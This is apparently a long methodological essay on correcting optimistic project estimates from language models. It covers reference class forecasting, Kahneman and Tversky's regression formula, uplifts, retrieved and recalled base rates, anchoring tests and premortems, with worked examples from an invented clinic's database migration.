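This method also compares remedies unfairly. If an outside-view prompt contains the same records that the researcher uses for scoring, the model can score well by copying the median into every answer. Its estimates would then match the records as a group, but they would not help anyone decide which project needs more time.

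### Why a gloomier plan proves little

After a premortem, a clinic's project plan may grow from one page to three while its estimated completion time stays at six weeks. The added detail may help the clinic prepare, but the estimate is just as optimistic. Lowering the estimated probability of success doesn't necessarily improve it. Moving every estimate from 90% to 60% improves the Brier score only if fewer than 75% of the plans succeed, and even then the new estimates don't distinguish the plans likely to succeed from those likely to fail.

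Researchers sometimes ask people or models to rate how realistic a plan looks. The raters don't know the outcome either, so they may give higher ratings to plans with more details and caveats. Even experts can be poor at predicting which ideas will work. Wen and colleagues had five researchers judge each of 45 pairs of AI research ideas, spending about nine minutes per pair, and the majority picked the better idea only 48.9% of the time. The experts were often misled by mathematically complex ideas that did not work. Language models without extra training did no better than guessing.

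Anyone using realism ratings should first show that the ratings predict outcomes, although an experienced project manager might be better at judging a clinic's schedule than people are at choosing between research ideas.

### A minimal experiment

A trial could compare the four remedies on real plans. It might use 200 small projects, such as record migrations and office moves, that start after the model's training data ends and are due to finish within three months. Before work begins, each organisation would write down the plan, the deadline, the budget and what counts as finished.

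The model then estimates the duration, the cost and the chance of meeting the deadline under six conditions.

| Condition | Instruction before the estimates |
|---|---|
| Plain | None |
| Length control | Summarise the plan in 300 words |
| Outside view | Say how similar past projects turned out and start from there |
| Premortem | Assume that the project has failed and explain why |
| Self-critique | Make a first estimate, then list its weakest assumptions and correct it |
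| Adversarial review | Find the reasons why this plan will fail |

The length control shows whether any extra writing has the same effect. The researchers run each condition five times per project, in fresh sessions, to average out random variation. This produces 6,000 sets of estimates. If they supply records of past projects, they should do so in all six conditions. Otherwise the outside-view prompt would benefit from extra information as well as from its instruction.

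The project teams must not see the estimates, so they can't act on them. The teams record every change of scope, and the researchers repeat the analysis without the projects whose scope changed substantially. An abandoned project counts as a missed deadline, although it has no duration to score.

For durations and costs, the researchers compare each estimate with the actual figure and report the average bias and the typical size of the error. For probabilities, they report calibration, AUROC and the Brier score.

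Researchers should also compare every remedy with a simple arithmetic correction. They first measure the average error of the plain estimates on the first 100 projects to finish, then use it to correct the plain estimates for the other 100. They multiply durations and costs by fixed factors and shift probabilities by a fixed number of points. The comparison shows whether a remedy does more than apply a uniform correction.

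With 100 projects left for the final comparison, the measured on-time rate would be uncertain by up to about ten percentage points in either direction. That is precise enough to detect a model that predicts a 90% chance of finishing on time when only half of the projects do, but probably not to distinguish two remedies with similar scores.

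## How does an outside-view prompt turn past projects into an estimate?

A team can know how similar projects turned out and still not use that knowledge to estimate its own. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells Kahneman's story of a team writing a new school curriculum in Israel. The members guessed that they would need 18 to 30 months. One of them, a curriculum expert, then recalled that about 40% of comparable teams had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also thought this team was slightly below average. The team ignored this information and finished eight years later.

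The team had a base rate but no rule for how much it should change their estimate. Kahneman and Tversky proposed one rule, and Flyvbjerg developed another for large construction projects. They designed both rules for human planners. The worked examples below are invented.

### Moving an estimate towards the average

Kahneman and Tversky describe five steps in which an analyst questions an expert. With a language model, the person who writes the prompt does the analyst's job.

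1. Choose a reference class.
2. Find the average outcome in that class and how widely outcomes vary.
3. Estimate the present case from its own details.
4. Judge how well estimates of this kind predict outcomes.
5. Move the estimate towards the class average, and move it further if such estimates predict poorly.

The last step uses a formula:

corrected estimate = class mean + r × (case estimate − class mean)

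Here r is the correlation between estimates and outcomes. The answer is the class mean if r is 0, because the details of the case then don't help predict the outcome, and the unadjusted case estimate if r is 1.

Suppose a larger clinic also wants to move its patient records, and a model given the plan estimates 10 weeks. Similar projects averaged 16 weeks, and r is 0.3. The corrected estimate is 16 + 0.3 × (10 − 16) = 14.2 weeks.

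Anyone with a record of past estimates and outcomes can calculate r. Finding r is harder when there is no record. Kahneman and Tversky suggest asking the expert how often they could correctly say which of two cases will turn out higher, then doubling that share and subtracting one. In their example, an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies when books of its type average 4,000. The editor expects to rank 80% of pairs correctly, so r is about 0.6 and the corrected forecast is 8,800 copies.

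By the same rule, an r of 0.3 means ranking 65% of pairs of migrations correctly. But the rule is crude. If estimates and outcomes are normally distributed, ranking 65% of pairs correctly corresponds to an r of about 0.45, which would make the clinic's estimate 13.3 weeks instead of 14.2.

Kahneman and Tversky warn that experts may overrate their own foresight, partly because they remember the times when a strong first impression proved right. A model's estimate of its own predictive accuracy needs checking too. For example, GPT-4.1's untrained guesses about which of two AI research ideas would work better imply an r of roughly zero, so on that task it would have been best to ignore its view of the individual ideas.

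The formula corrects estimates that are too extreme, which is a different fault from optimism. If the model had estimated 30 weeks, the formula would have lowered the estimate to 20.2. The formula also removes only part of a consistent bias. If the model's estimates for this class average 10 weeks and the projects average 16, the corrected estimates will average 14.2, which is still too low. If the six-week bias is known, adding six weeks to each estimate before applying the formula corrects for it.

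The model may already have allowed for its own uncertainty, in which case the prompt would correct the estimate twice. To apply Kahneman and Tversky's check to the clinic, the prompt would ask what share of past migrations looked easier than this one and what share took less than 10 weeks. If both answers are 15%, the model has based its estimate directly on its impression, and the correction applies. If only 5% looked easier but 15% were faster, the model has already moved its estimate towards the average, and the full correction would go too far.

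The same reasoning gives a range for a single case. Under standard assumptions, its width is the width of the range for the class multiplied by √(1 − r²). If 90% of similar migrations took between 6 and 26 weeks, a range of 20 weeks, and r is 0.3, the 90% range for this clinic should still be about 19 weeks wide. A model's answer of "10 weeks, give or take one" is therefore far too narrow.

### Adding an uplift

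In Flyvbjerg's method, reference class forecasting, the planner uses the errors in past estimates to adjust a new one. The planner collects similar finished projects, calculates the percentage by which each exceeded its estimate, and raises the new estimate by a percentage called the uplift. The size of the uplift depends on how much risk of an overrun the planner will accept. The UK government adopted the method for large transport projects in 2004.

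Suppose the clinic's software supplier has records of ten migrations. Dividing the actual time by the estimated time for each gives these ratios, in order:

0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 1.6, 1.8, 2.2, 3.4

The median is 1.4, halfway between the fifth and sixth values. Multiplying the 10-week estimate by 1.4 gives 14 weeks, a schedule the project has about an even chance of meeting. The eighth value is 1.8, which gives 18 weeks. Eight of the ten past projects would have finished on time if their estimates had been multiplied by 1.8.

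With only ten past projects to go on, the chance of finishing within 18 weeks is about 73%, rather than 80%. If the new migration is one more project of the same kind, its ratio is equally likely to fall in any of the eleven gaps below, between and above the ten past ratios. Eight of those gaps lie below 1.8, which gives a chance of 8 in 11. Using the ninth ratio instead extends the schedule to 22 weeks and raises the chance of meeting it to about 82%.

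Flyvbjerg recommends the median for investors with many projects, because savings on one can pay for overruns on another. For a single project with no spare money, he recommends a figure that would have covered 80% or 90% of past projects. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) draws the same distinction, and *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* (2019) applies the method to a planned Swiss repository for radioactive waste. The uplifts published in these papers, which are the percentages added to an initial estimate, vary widely.

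| Past projects | Estimate corrected | Uplift for a 50% chance of staying within it | Uplift for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads (Flyvbjerg) | Cost | 15% | 32% |
| Rail (Flyvbjerg) | Cost | 40% | 57% |
| Hong Kong roadworks | Cost | 13% | 44% |
| Nuclear plants and waste stores | Cost | 67% | 202% |
| Nuclear plants and waste stores | Schedule | 40% | 104% |

The two sets of road projects have almost the same median overrun, but the uplifts for an 80% chance differ by 12 percentage points. Prompting only for the typical overrun would not reveal this difference.

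The method gave higher estimates than the promoter's for a planned tram line in Edinburgh. The promoter had put the basic cost at £255 million and added 25% for contingencies and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. In 2004, the consultants Ove Arup applied the rail uplifts to the basic cost instead. They estimated £357 million for an even chance of staying within budget and £400 million for an 80% chance.

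Flyvbjerg concedes that contractors may spend a generous budget reserve simply because it is there, and the same could easily happen to extra weeks in a schedule.

For the clinic, the closest category in Flyvbjerg's paper is IT system development. The paper lists a cost uplift of 10% to 200% for that category, without a distribution showing which part of the range is likely. Applying the uplift to the smaller clinic's $18,000 budget gives an estimate of $19,800 to $54,000.

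### Two answers to two questions

The results of 14.2 and 14 weeks are close only by coincidence. Kahneman and Tversky's formula gives a best single guess of how long this project will take, while an uplift is the amount to add to an estimate so that it has a chosen probability of being enough.

The two methods also use different records. If similar projects had averaged 30 weeks instead of 16, the formula would give 24 weeks. The uplift method would still give 14 if the ten ratios stayed the same, because it depends only on how far past projects missed their estimates, not on how long they took.

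The clinic's manager could use 14.2 weeks to compare this system with a rival one, and 18 or 22 weeks to decide when to cancel the contract for the old database. Applying both corrections in turn would be a mistake, because the ratio of 1.8 describes uncorrected estimates. Multiplying 14.2 by 1.8 would give almost 26 weeks.

An uplift also depends on who made the estimates. If the supplier's ten ratios compare human estimates with outcomes, they measure how optimistic the supplier's planners were, and the model may be more or less optimistic. The manager should either use ratios from the model's own earlier estimates or apply the supplier's ratios to a human's estimate.

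Both methods can change the order of the estimates only when the projects fall into different classes. For example, £100 million estimates for a road and a railway become £132 million and £157 million at the 80% level.

### From procedure to prompt

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on questions about future events. One of its prompts is a useful historical example. People with strong forecasting records wrote it for models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to produce probabilities rather than project schedules.

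The prompt has fifteen steps. After rephrasing the question, the model must choose the best reference class it can and give a base rate that leaves out anything unique to the question. The class should be as specific as possible without making the base rate too uncertain. For example, if the question is whether a certain democracy will go to war within a year, the model should use the rate for democracies rather than the rate for all countries.

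The model then lists reasons the probability might be higher or lower than the base rate and assigns each a size in percentage points. It ranks these reasons, considers unlikely ways the question could resolve, and gives a first probability. In the remaining steps, it makes a second estimate using betting odds and related events, then chooses how to weight the two estimates.

This covers most of Kahneman and Tversky's procedure, but it has no step for checking how well reasons of this kind have predicted outcomes. It leaves the model to choose how far to move from the base rate. The shorter base-rate prompt that Schoenegger and colleagues tested also lacks this check.

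A prompt for project schedules could fill it by asking for the ingredients separately:

1. In one session, describe the project in a single sentence. Ask for three kinds of finished project to compare it with, and for the average duration, the range and the source of the figures for each.
2. In a new session, supply the full plan and ask for an estimate based on its details.
3. Ask how often the model could tell which of two such plans would take longer, and check the answer against past results if there are any.
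4. Apply the formula in a spreadsheet.

Using two sessions stops the model from choosing a reference class that agrees with its own draft. The source matters because a model can state an average from memory that no record supports. An agent that can run code could do the last step itself. In *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave forecasting agents a tool for running code and listed base-rate estimation among its uses. This four-step version follows from the method, but it is a suggestion that still needs testing.

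### A project belongs to many classes

The main objection to the outside view, known as the reference class problem, is that every project belongs to many classes with different base rates. The clinic's migration is a medical IT project, a database migration, a project at a small business, and a project run by this manager. The projects in a narrower class are more like the migration, but there are fewer of them, and the narrowest class contains only the migration itself.

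Kahneman and Tversky discuss this trade-off in estimating a new book's sales. Books by the same author are the most natural comparison, but the new one could sell more or fewer copies than any of them. All hardcover novels would provide plenty of data but include very different books. Kahneman and Tversky suggest that books on the same topic may be the best compromise. This is sensible advice, but the choice still depends on judgement.

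The estimate can depend heavily on which class of past projects is used. *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* considered several classes that Switzerland's deep underground store for nuclear waste could belong to. The median cost overrun was 73% for stores of low- and intermediate-level waste, 68% for new nuclear power stations, 40% for stores of high-level waste, 33% for underground mines and 0% for the deepest mines.

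The study tested which of these classes differed statistically. It combined the nuclear classes because it found no significant differences among them, and left out the mines because their costs had overrun significantly less. Testing the classes is better than choosing one by intuition, but the two kinds of waste store had only 11 projects each, and a test on so few can easily miss a real difference.

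The choice of class mattered far less for time, because the median schedule overrun was between 40% and 50% in all five classes. Kahneman and Tversky had suggested that percentage overruns may be easier to compare across different projects than total costs. Their suggestion held for the repository's schedule but not for its budget.

The usual reply to the objection is to use several reference classes and see whether they agree. Suppose the larger clinic finds that moves to the same booking system took 11 weeks on average, record migrations at medical practices took 16, and its own earlier IT projects took 22. If the case estimate is 10 weeks and r is 0.3 for all three classes, the corrected estimates are 10.7, 14.2 and 18.4 weeks.

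Their average is 14.4 weeks, but the spread may be more useful to the manager. It shows that the choice of class can change the estimate by almost eight weeks. The manager could then ask why earlier projects at this clinic took so long, and whether the cause remains. A simple average is also hard to defend if one class has three projects and another has sixty, or if the same projects appear in two classes.

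Sometimes no closely matching class of past projects exists. No fleet of fusion power plants has been built, for example, so the UK's STEP fusion programme uses a mixed class of fission plants, large scientific facilities, space missions and transport projects. Woodruff, Durham and colleagues (2026) describe this approach in *Extension of the Fusion Power Plant Costing Standard*. They acknowledge that risks in those fields may not carry over to fusion, but see no other practical way to base a correction on data.

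### How a model can undo the correction

A model can produce a sound base rate and then generate reasons why it does not apply. Suppose it starts from the average of 16 weeks. It subtracts two weeks because the clinic's supplier is experienced, two because the records are tidy, and one and a half because the staff are keen, then adds half a week for the holidays. The result is 11 weeks, only one week more than its original estimate.

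Each reason may be true, but many of the past projects probably also had experienced suppliers and keen staff, so the average of 16 weeks already includes their effect.

In human planners, this habit is called uniqueness bias. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) describes it as a tendency to see one's project as more singular than it is, which makes managers think they have little to learn from other projects. Often the project is new only to the people or the place involved. A clinic may change its booking system once in ten years, while the system's supplier makes such changes for customers every month.

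According to *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (2014), managers who see their projects as unique perform significantly worse than other managers. The belief may not cause the poor results, since unusual projects may also be harder, and the finding does not show that language models share the bias. But a prompt that asks for reasons to deviate from the base rate makes it easy for a model to produce them.

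The formula can be used to detect when a model adjusts too far from the class average. Here the class average and the model's own estimate were six weeks apart, and the model moved five of those weeks back toward its own estimate, which implies an r of 5/6, or about 0.83. By Kahneman and Tversky's rough rule, the model would have to rank about 92% of pairs of migrations correctly to justify that r. If it has ranked only 65% correctly in the past, its adjustments are far too large.

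Guidance for human planners requires strong evidence for such adjustments. Flyvbjerg would allow a smaller uplift only with evidence that the planners are significantly better at estimating costs than those behind the past projects. The *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) says that downward adjustments should pass "a critical test of objectivity", so a confident explanation of why the clinic is different would not be enough.

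Some differences do matter. If the clinic's old system can already export records in the new format, its migration may well finish sooner. The manager can ask the supplier how long migrations took at other clinics with the same export feature, instead of letting the model decide how many weeks it saves. If those migrations averaged 13 weeks, that becomes the new class mean, and the corrected estimate is 12.1 weeks.

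## Should the model recall the base rate or look it up?

The averages of 16 and 13 weeks in the clinic example came from records of past migrations. The base-rate prompt that Schoenegger and colleagues tested includes no records, so the model has to recall a figure from its training. The model could instead look up records of similar projects, or be shown how its own earlier estimates turned out.

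Looking up the base rate is probably better than recalling it, but the evidence is indirect. A limited search found no experiment that compared a model's errors on the same projects when it recalled the base rate and when it looked it up. The closest result comes from *ForecastGym* (2026), a benchmark for agents that forecast events, where every model scored better when it had evidence to read than when it answered from memory. That evidence didn't necessarily include records of similar past events, so the result doesn't show that base rates caused the gain.

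### Recalled base rates

A model can remember roughly what happened and still get the details wrong. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon, 2026) gives the example of a model that knew an actress had won an Emmy but placed the ceremony a week late. A model can also invent a plausible figure when it remembers nothing.

Bhaskara and colleagues studied whether such errors go together with bad forecasts. They asked four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, about 1,300 questions from the prediction market Polymarket that had resolved in 2023 and 2024. The researchers told the models to state an outcome only if they remembered it. For each new question a model forecast, the researchers then found the ten most similar old questions and checked how well the model had recalled their outcomes.

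Forecasts were worst when the model misremembered the similar events. When it recalled all ten outcomes wrongly, the squared error of its forecast was about 0.20 higher than when it recalled all ten correctly but got some details wrong. When it answered that it remembered none of them, the error was only about 0.07 higher than that same baseline. Getting the details right as well made no clear difference. An outside-view prompt should therefore let the model answer that it doesn't know.

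The study can't show that false memories caused the bad forecasts, because poor coverage of a topic in the training data may harm both recall and forecasting. The researchers also didn't give the models any records, so we can't tell how much looking up the outcomes would have helped.

Recalled figures may also be too favourable, because people write about their successes more often than their failures. Suppose that 50 of 100 clinics finish their migrations on time. Twenty of those 50 publish an account, but only five of the late ones do. A model that recalled every account perfectly would give an on-time rate of 80%, when the true rate is 50%. This argument doesn't measure the bias, and famous failures such as the Sydney Opera House could push recalled figures the other way.

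An easy way to test a recalled base rate is to ask for it in several fresh sessions. If the answers are 8, 14 and 25 weeks, the model has no stable figure. Matching answers are less informative, since the model may repeat the same mistake each time.

### Records of similar projects

The clearest evidence for retrieval comes from predicting how AI training runs will go. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave language models the settings of a training run and the first 20% of its progress curve, and asked them to predict the rest. In one experiment, they also gave GPT-5.6 Sol the complete curves of the three most similar past runs, excluding runs from the same set of experiments because those would have nearly given away the answer.

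The past runs from a database of 1,726 reduced the average error by 39% across 123 questions. Those from a database of 17 reduced it by 10%, which was too small to distinguish from no effect. The larger database helped because it contained closer matches.

This experiment isolates the effect of retrieved precedents but doesn't compare them with recalled ones. Without the past runs, GPT-5.6 Sol worked from the beginning of the curve and the settings, and nobody asked it to state a base rate. The 39% measures only the size of the errors, so it doesn't show whether the remaining errors were optimistic. Training runs are also a favourable case because computers log them in a standard form, while two clinics may define the start of a migration differently.

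Much of the benefit came from the records themselves. Given the same three past runs, a specialised curve-predicting program had a skill score of 0.82 and GPT-5.6 Sol had 0.80, where 0 is no better than repeating the last observed value and 1 is perfect. A simpler calculation that transferred the past curves to the new run scored 0.60.

Records of related cases helped the models more than extra effort did. Zhao and colleagues let Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol work as agents that could open files, run code and, in one version, search the literature. This changed their skill scores by at most 0.11 and cost roughly 2 to 18 times as much as a single answer. In a pilot with 50 questions, adding the curves of related runs reduced the error by 24% for Opus 5 and 44% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For the clinic, a supplier's list of past migrations may similarly help more than an agent's long search of the web.

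The study of AI research ideas found more mixed results. Wen and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, before any special training, on 600 pairs of ideas.

| Material given to GPT-4.1 | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| The two ideas only | 42.0% |
| The ideas and abstracts of related papers | 38.8% |
| The ideas and summaries of whole related papers | 53.0% |

The researchers asked each question twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong, so scores can fall below 50%. Abstracts made the model favour older ideas, while summaries of the whole papers reduced this bias. Giving the model a short search result can therefore be worse than giving it none.

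Training on past pairs later raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 51.9% to 77%. The model had the same search tool before and after training, so the gain is not evidence for retrieval.

A web search for migrations can be as biased towards success as the model's memory, because it finds the accounts that people chose to publish. It may also return poor matches. In *ForecastGym*, an agent that searched its memory with BM25, a keyword-search method, did significantly worse than the standard version, as did an agent with no memory.

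Old cases can also skew the base rate. Suppose the supplier introduced a better export tool last year. The five migrations before the change took 20 weeks on average, and the five since took 10. A clinic that used the new tool but planned from the overall average of 15 weeks would allow five weeks too many.

### Examples in software effort estimation

Shetty, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Agile Story Point Estimation with Large Language Models*, asked four models to predict the story points, or effort ratings, that teams in 16 software projects had given to everyday tasks. The models answered once without examples and again after seeing five rated tasks from the same project. One set of examples covered the whole range from small tasks to large ones, and another represented the five most common ratings.

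| Model | No examples | Examples across the range | Most common ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

The figures are correlations between the predicted and actual ratings, averaged over the projects. Examples helped all four models on average, but not on every project. With examples across the range, Kimi K2's correlation rose from 0.32 to 0.52 on one project and fell from 0.23 to 0.16 on another.

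The researchers chose the examples based on their ratings rather than their similarity to the new task, so this was not a full test of retrieval. The results also don't measure optimism, because adding the same amount to every estimate would leave the correlation unchanged.

*Impact of Request Formats on Effort Estimation* (Çalıklı and Alhamed, 2025) describes an earlier study that did measure the size of the errors. Tawosi and colleagues (2023) used an optimisation program to choose the examples given to a model. This improved its story point estimates by more than 50% on average, compared with giving it no examples. The average error treats high and low estimates alike, so it doesn't show whether the remaining errors tended to be too high or too low.

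Shetty and colleagues also found that models ranked tasks more accurately when they rated each one separately than when they compared two at a time. DeepSeek-V3.2 put 74% of pairs in the right order when it rated tasks separately, but 63% when asked which of two tasks needed more effort. Anyone using pairs of past projects to find r, the correlation between estimates and outcomes, should therefore collect a separate estimate for each project and then compare them.

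### The model's own track record

Unlike records of other people's projects, a model's own past results could reveal its bias. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested whether models learn from such results on coding tasks. They offered each model nine contracts in a row. For each one, the model estimated its chance of solving the task and decided whether to accept. A correct solution earned $1, and a wrong one cost $1.

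The researchers kept the earlier contracts and their results in the prompt and told the models that accepting a contract and failing was a sign of overconfidence. They chose tasks so that each model could solve half of them on average, which means a well-calibrated model's estimates should have averaged 50%.

Every model was still overconfident at the ninth contract. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 became less overconfident and earned substantially more, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed and roughly broke even. Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models, so a more capable model didn't always learn more from its results.

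Even the successful models mostly became more cautious rather than better at recognising which tasks they could solve. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, lowered its estimates somewhat and by the fifth contract was accepting only about half the time, but its AUROC did not improve.

Caution alone can still be profitable. A model that accepts every contract solves half of them, so it breaks even on average. If it accepts only the half it rates highest and solves 65% of those, it earns an average of 30 cents per accepted contract, or 15 cents per contract offered.

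The track record in this experiment covered at most eight earlier contracts, and a model learned the results only of those it had accepted. A model that solves half of its tasks will solve at least six out of eight about 14% of the time by luck, and its record will then seem to justify high confidence. Barkan and colleagues also had to turn off hidden reasoning, because a model could otherwise have solved the task before predicting whether it could. Models that reason first might learn more from their results.

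A planner faces the same problem with small samples. The clinic's assistant may have only three earlier schedules with known outcomes, perhaps for different kinds of work. The record may also become irrelevant when the developer replaces the model.

Someone should record the results of past tasks, because models are poor at reconstructing them. Garikaparthi found that models' estimates of how long a finished task had taken were often wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents how long 23 finished tasks had taken. GPT-5.6 Sol was typically off by a factor of 1.07 when it could see timestamps and other time cues. Without them, it was typically off by a factor of 5.38, or 1.7 if short exam questions are excluded. So for a model's own past running times, looking up the figure was clearly better than guessing.

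Some systems keep such a record automatically. *ForecastCompass* (2026) uses resolved forecasts to build notes on calibration for later questions, and *Learning to Wait* (2025) gives an agent a summary of its previous attempt, including how long it took. *ForecastGym* warns that errors can persist in notes that a model writes for itself. A plain table of estimates and outcomes is safer because it leaves less room for the model's explanations of its errors.

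### A supplied number is also an anchor

An anchor is a number that pulls an estimate towards itself, even if the number is irrelevant. A good base rate should also pull the estimate, so it can be hard to tell whether a model has weighed the base rate sensibly or just stayed close to it.

Çalıklı and Alhamed tested anchoring in software effort estimates from GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1. They repeated experiments first done with people, using 88 project specifications for each version of the question. One version asked how much effort the project required. The other first asked how much of the project a team could complete in 30 work-hours, then asked for the total effort. The second version led to lower estimates, and the models' answers showed signs of anchoring on the 30 hours.

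In the first of the original experiments, software professionals gave a median estimate of 220 work-hours when asked about the whole project, but 85 when first asked how much they could finish in a week. The clinic's manager should therefore ask "How long will the migration take?" rather than "How much can we migrate in six weeks?"

The number in these experiments was a time limit, not a base rate, and the models are now old. Whether current models anchor on base rates in the same way is a separate question, but it is easy to test. The usual measure is the anchoring index:

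anchoring index = difference between the estimates / difference between the anchors

In an earlier experiment with people, one group saw a suggestion of 2 months for a software project and estimated 5.1 months on average. Another group saw 20 months and estimated 15.4. The index is (15.4 − 5.1) / (20 − 2), or about 0.57.

An irrelevant number should have an index of zero, but under Kahneman and Tversky's correction formula, a relevant base rate such as a class average should have an index of 1 − r. If r is 0.3, raising the average from 12 weeks to 20 should raise the estimate by 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 weeks.

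To test whether a model is anchoring, the manager can give it the same plan in two fresh sessions, stating that similar clinics took an average of 12 weeks in one and 20 weeks in the other. In two more sessions, the manager leaves out the average and states instead that the clinic's photocopier lease has 12 or 20 weeks left. If changing the lease figure shifts the estimate about as much as changing the average does, the model is anchoring.

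### Checking a retrieved class

Before using a retrieved base rate, the manager should check four things.

1. **Source.** Open the original record and confirm that it contains the figure. Check also that it measures the same thing, since one supplier may count from the signing of the contract and another from the first export.
2. **Number of cases.** With only five comparable cases, the new project has a one-in-six chance of taking longer than all of them. With twenty, the chance is one in 21.
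3. **Inclusion rule.** Find out who chose the cases, which years they cover, and whether they include projects that people abandoned.
4. **Spread.** Ask for the individual durations, because an average of 13 weeks could come from projects that all took about 13 or from a mixture of 5 and 40.

Suppose an agent reports that migrations with the clinic's export tool take nine weeks on average. The manager opens the agent's source and finds five success stories on the supplier's website, with durations of 6, 7, 8, 10 and 14 weeks. She asks for every migration that used the tool, and the supplier lists twelve. One clinic gave up, and the other eleven took 6, 7, 8, 10, 11, 12, 14, 15, 17, 19 and 24 weeks. Those eleven averaged 13 weeks, and only three of the twelve clinics finished within nine.

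## What does a premortem change?

A supplier's records can show how long migrations usually take, but not what might delay the next one. In a premortem, planners assume that the project has already failed and look for possible causes. In experiments, premortems lower people's confidence and can help teams find risks. Related prompts have reduced the number of mistakes in language models' plans. None of these experiments tested whether a premortem makes time or cost estimates more accurate.

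### Klein's procedure

*Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes an exercise for a project team. After a briefing on the plan, the leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. For a few minutes, everyone writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, including those they would normally not mention for fear of causing offence. They take turns reading out one reason each, starting with the project manager, until every reason is recorded. The manager then reviews the list for ways to strengthen the plan.

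In a premortem, team members assume the plan has failed and explain what went wrong, rather than asking what might go wrong as they would in an ordinary review. In one of Klein's examples, a team was preparing software for military planners. A member who had stayed silent through a long kickoff meeting used the premortem to point out that one algorithm would take hours to run on some of the laptops in the field. The developers already had a faster version that they had been reluctant to mention, and the team switched to it.

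Klein's procedure ends with a stronger plan and has no step for changing the deadline or the budget. A prompt for a language model therefore needs some additions. For the small clinic's six-week migration, it could work like this:

1. **Assume failure at a stated date.** "It is the end of week seven, and the clinic is still using its old database. Explain what happened."
2. **List the causes.** Ask which step of the plan each cause affects, or which step is missing.
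3. **Judge their likelihood.** In a new session that does not assume failure, ask how many of 100 similar migrations would have each problem, and how long it would delay them.
4. **Revise the plan.** Add, move or remove steps to deal with the likeliest and longest delays.
5. **Revise the estimate.** Ask how long the new plan will take.

The first step deliberately describes an ordinary delay, because if the prompt says the project ended in disaster, the model may write about cyberattacks and lawsuits and overlook duplicate records.

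### From causes to weeks

Suppose the clinic's premortem produces four causes, and the model then gives these figures:

| Cause | Chance | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate records need merging | 30% | 2 weeks |
| The exported file will not load | 20% | 3 weeks |
| A receptionist is ill during training | 25% | 1 week |
| The supplier is late for the switch-over | 10% | 2 weeks |

The manager can get different schedules from the same list of problems, depending on how they use it. Adding all the delays to the original six weeks gives 14 weeks, but all four problems are unlikely to happen together. Weighting each delay by its probability gives an average total delay of 1.65 weeks, for an estimate of about 7.7 weeks. If the problems are independent and their delays add up, there is a 38% chance that none of them happens and an 87% chance that nine weeks is enough.

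All of these figures depend on the model's guesses about chances and delays. They also depend on the length of the list, since a model asked for eight causes will usually give eight. They assume that the work takes six weeks if none of the listed problems happens. If similar clinics took eleven weeks on average, the listed problems account for only about a third of the five extra weeks. The rest could come from problems that the model missed or from steps that take longer than planned.

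Revising the plan can also shorten the estimate, so the new estimate should come last. If the clinic tries a small export in week one, the chance of a serious loading problem might fall from 20% to 5%, which would reduce the average delay from 1.65 weeks to 1.2.

The likelihood step needs a separate session because a premortem assumes that the plan has failed. In a premortem of a data migration, a model might say that duplicate records explain half of the imagined delays. If 40% of similar migrations run late, the chance that duplicates will delay this one is 20%, not 50%. The 40% has to come from past projects, not from the premortem.

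Telling the model to forget the assumed failure may not stop it from influencing the model's judgements. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) cites earlier work in which models' judgements about clinical timelines shifted after the models learned the outcome. A premortem's outcome is imaginary, so the effect may differ, but a fresh session avoids the problem.

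### Experiments with people

Klein supports the method with a 1989 study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington. He writes that imagining that an event had already happened improved people's ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%. According to *The premortem*, an online chapter that reviews the evidence, the study actually found that people gave about 30% more reasons, but it did not assess the quality of those reasons.

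Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, had 178 university students assess a lockdown plan for H1N1 flu. *The premortem* reports that imagining that the plan had failed lowered confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons or only cons. When the students then came up with solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group. The study measured confidence but not results, so it can't show whether the fall or the recovery was justified.

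A smaller experiment distinguished the effect of imagining failure from that of imagining the future in general. In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott gave 53 students a university's plan for responding to a possible security breach. Students who imagined the plan failing lost more confidence than those who imagined it succeeding or did an unrelated task.

A premortem can reduce overconfidence without leading people to prepare better. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports three studies and a pilot in which a total of 2,345 people predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set health goals or solved anagrams. The premortem reduced overconfidence, especially compared with imagining success. But people also blamed more of their imagined failures on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, and they were no more likely to take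 action to improve their results. If a model has the same tendency, its premortem of a plan for a clinic might attribute the failure to a supplier and miss a missing step in the plan itself. The prompt could ask separately for causes that the clinic can prevent.

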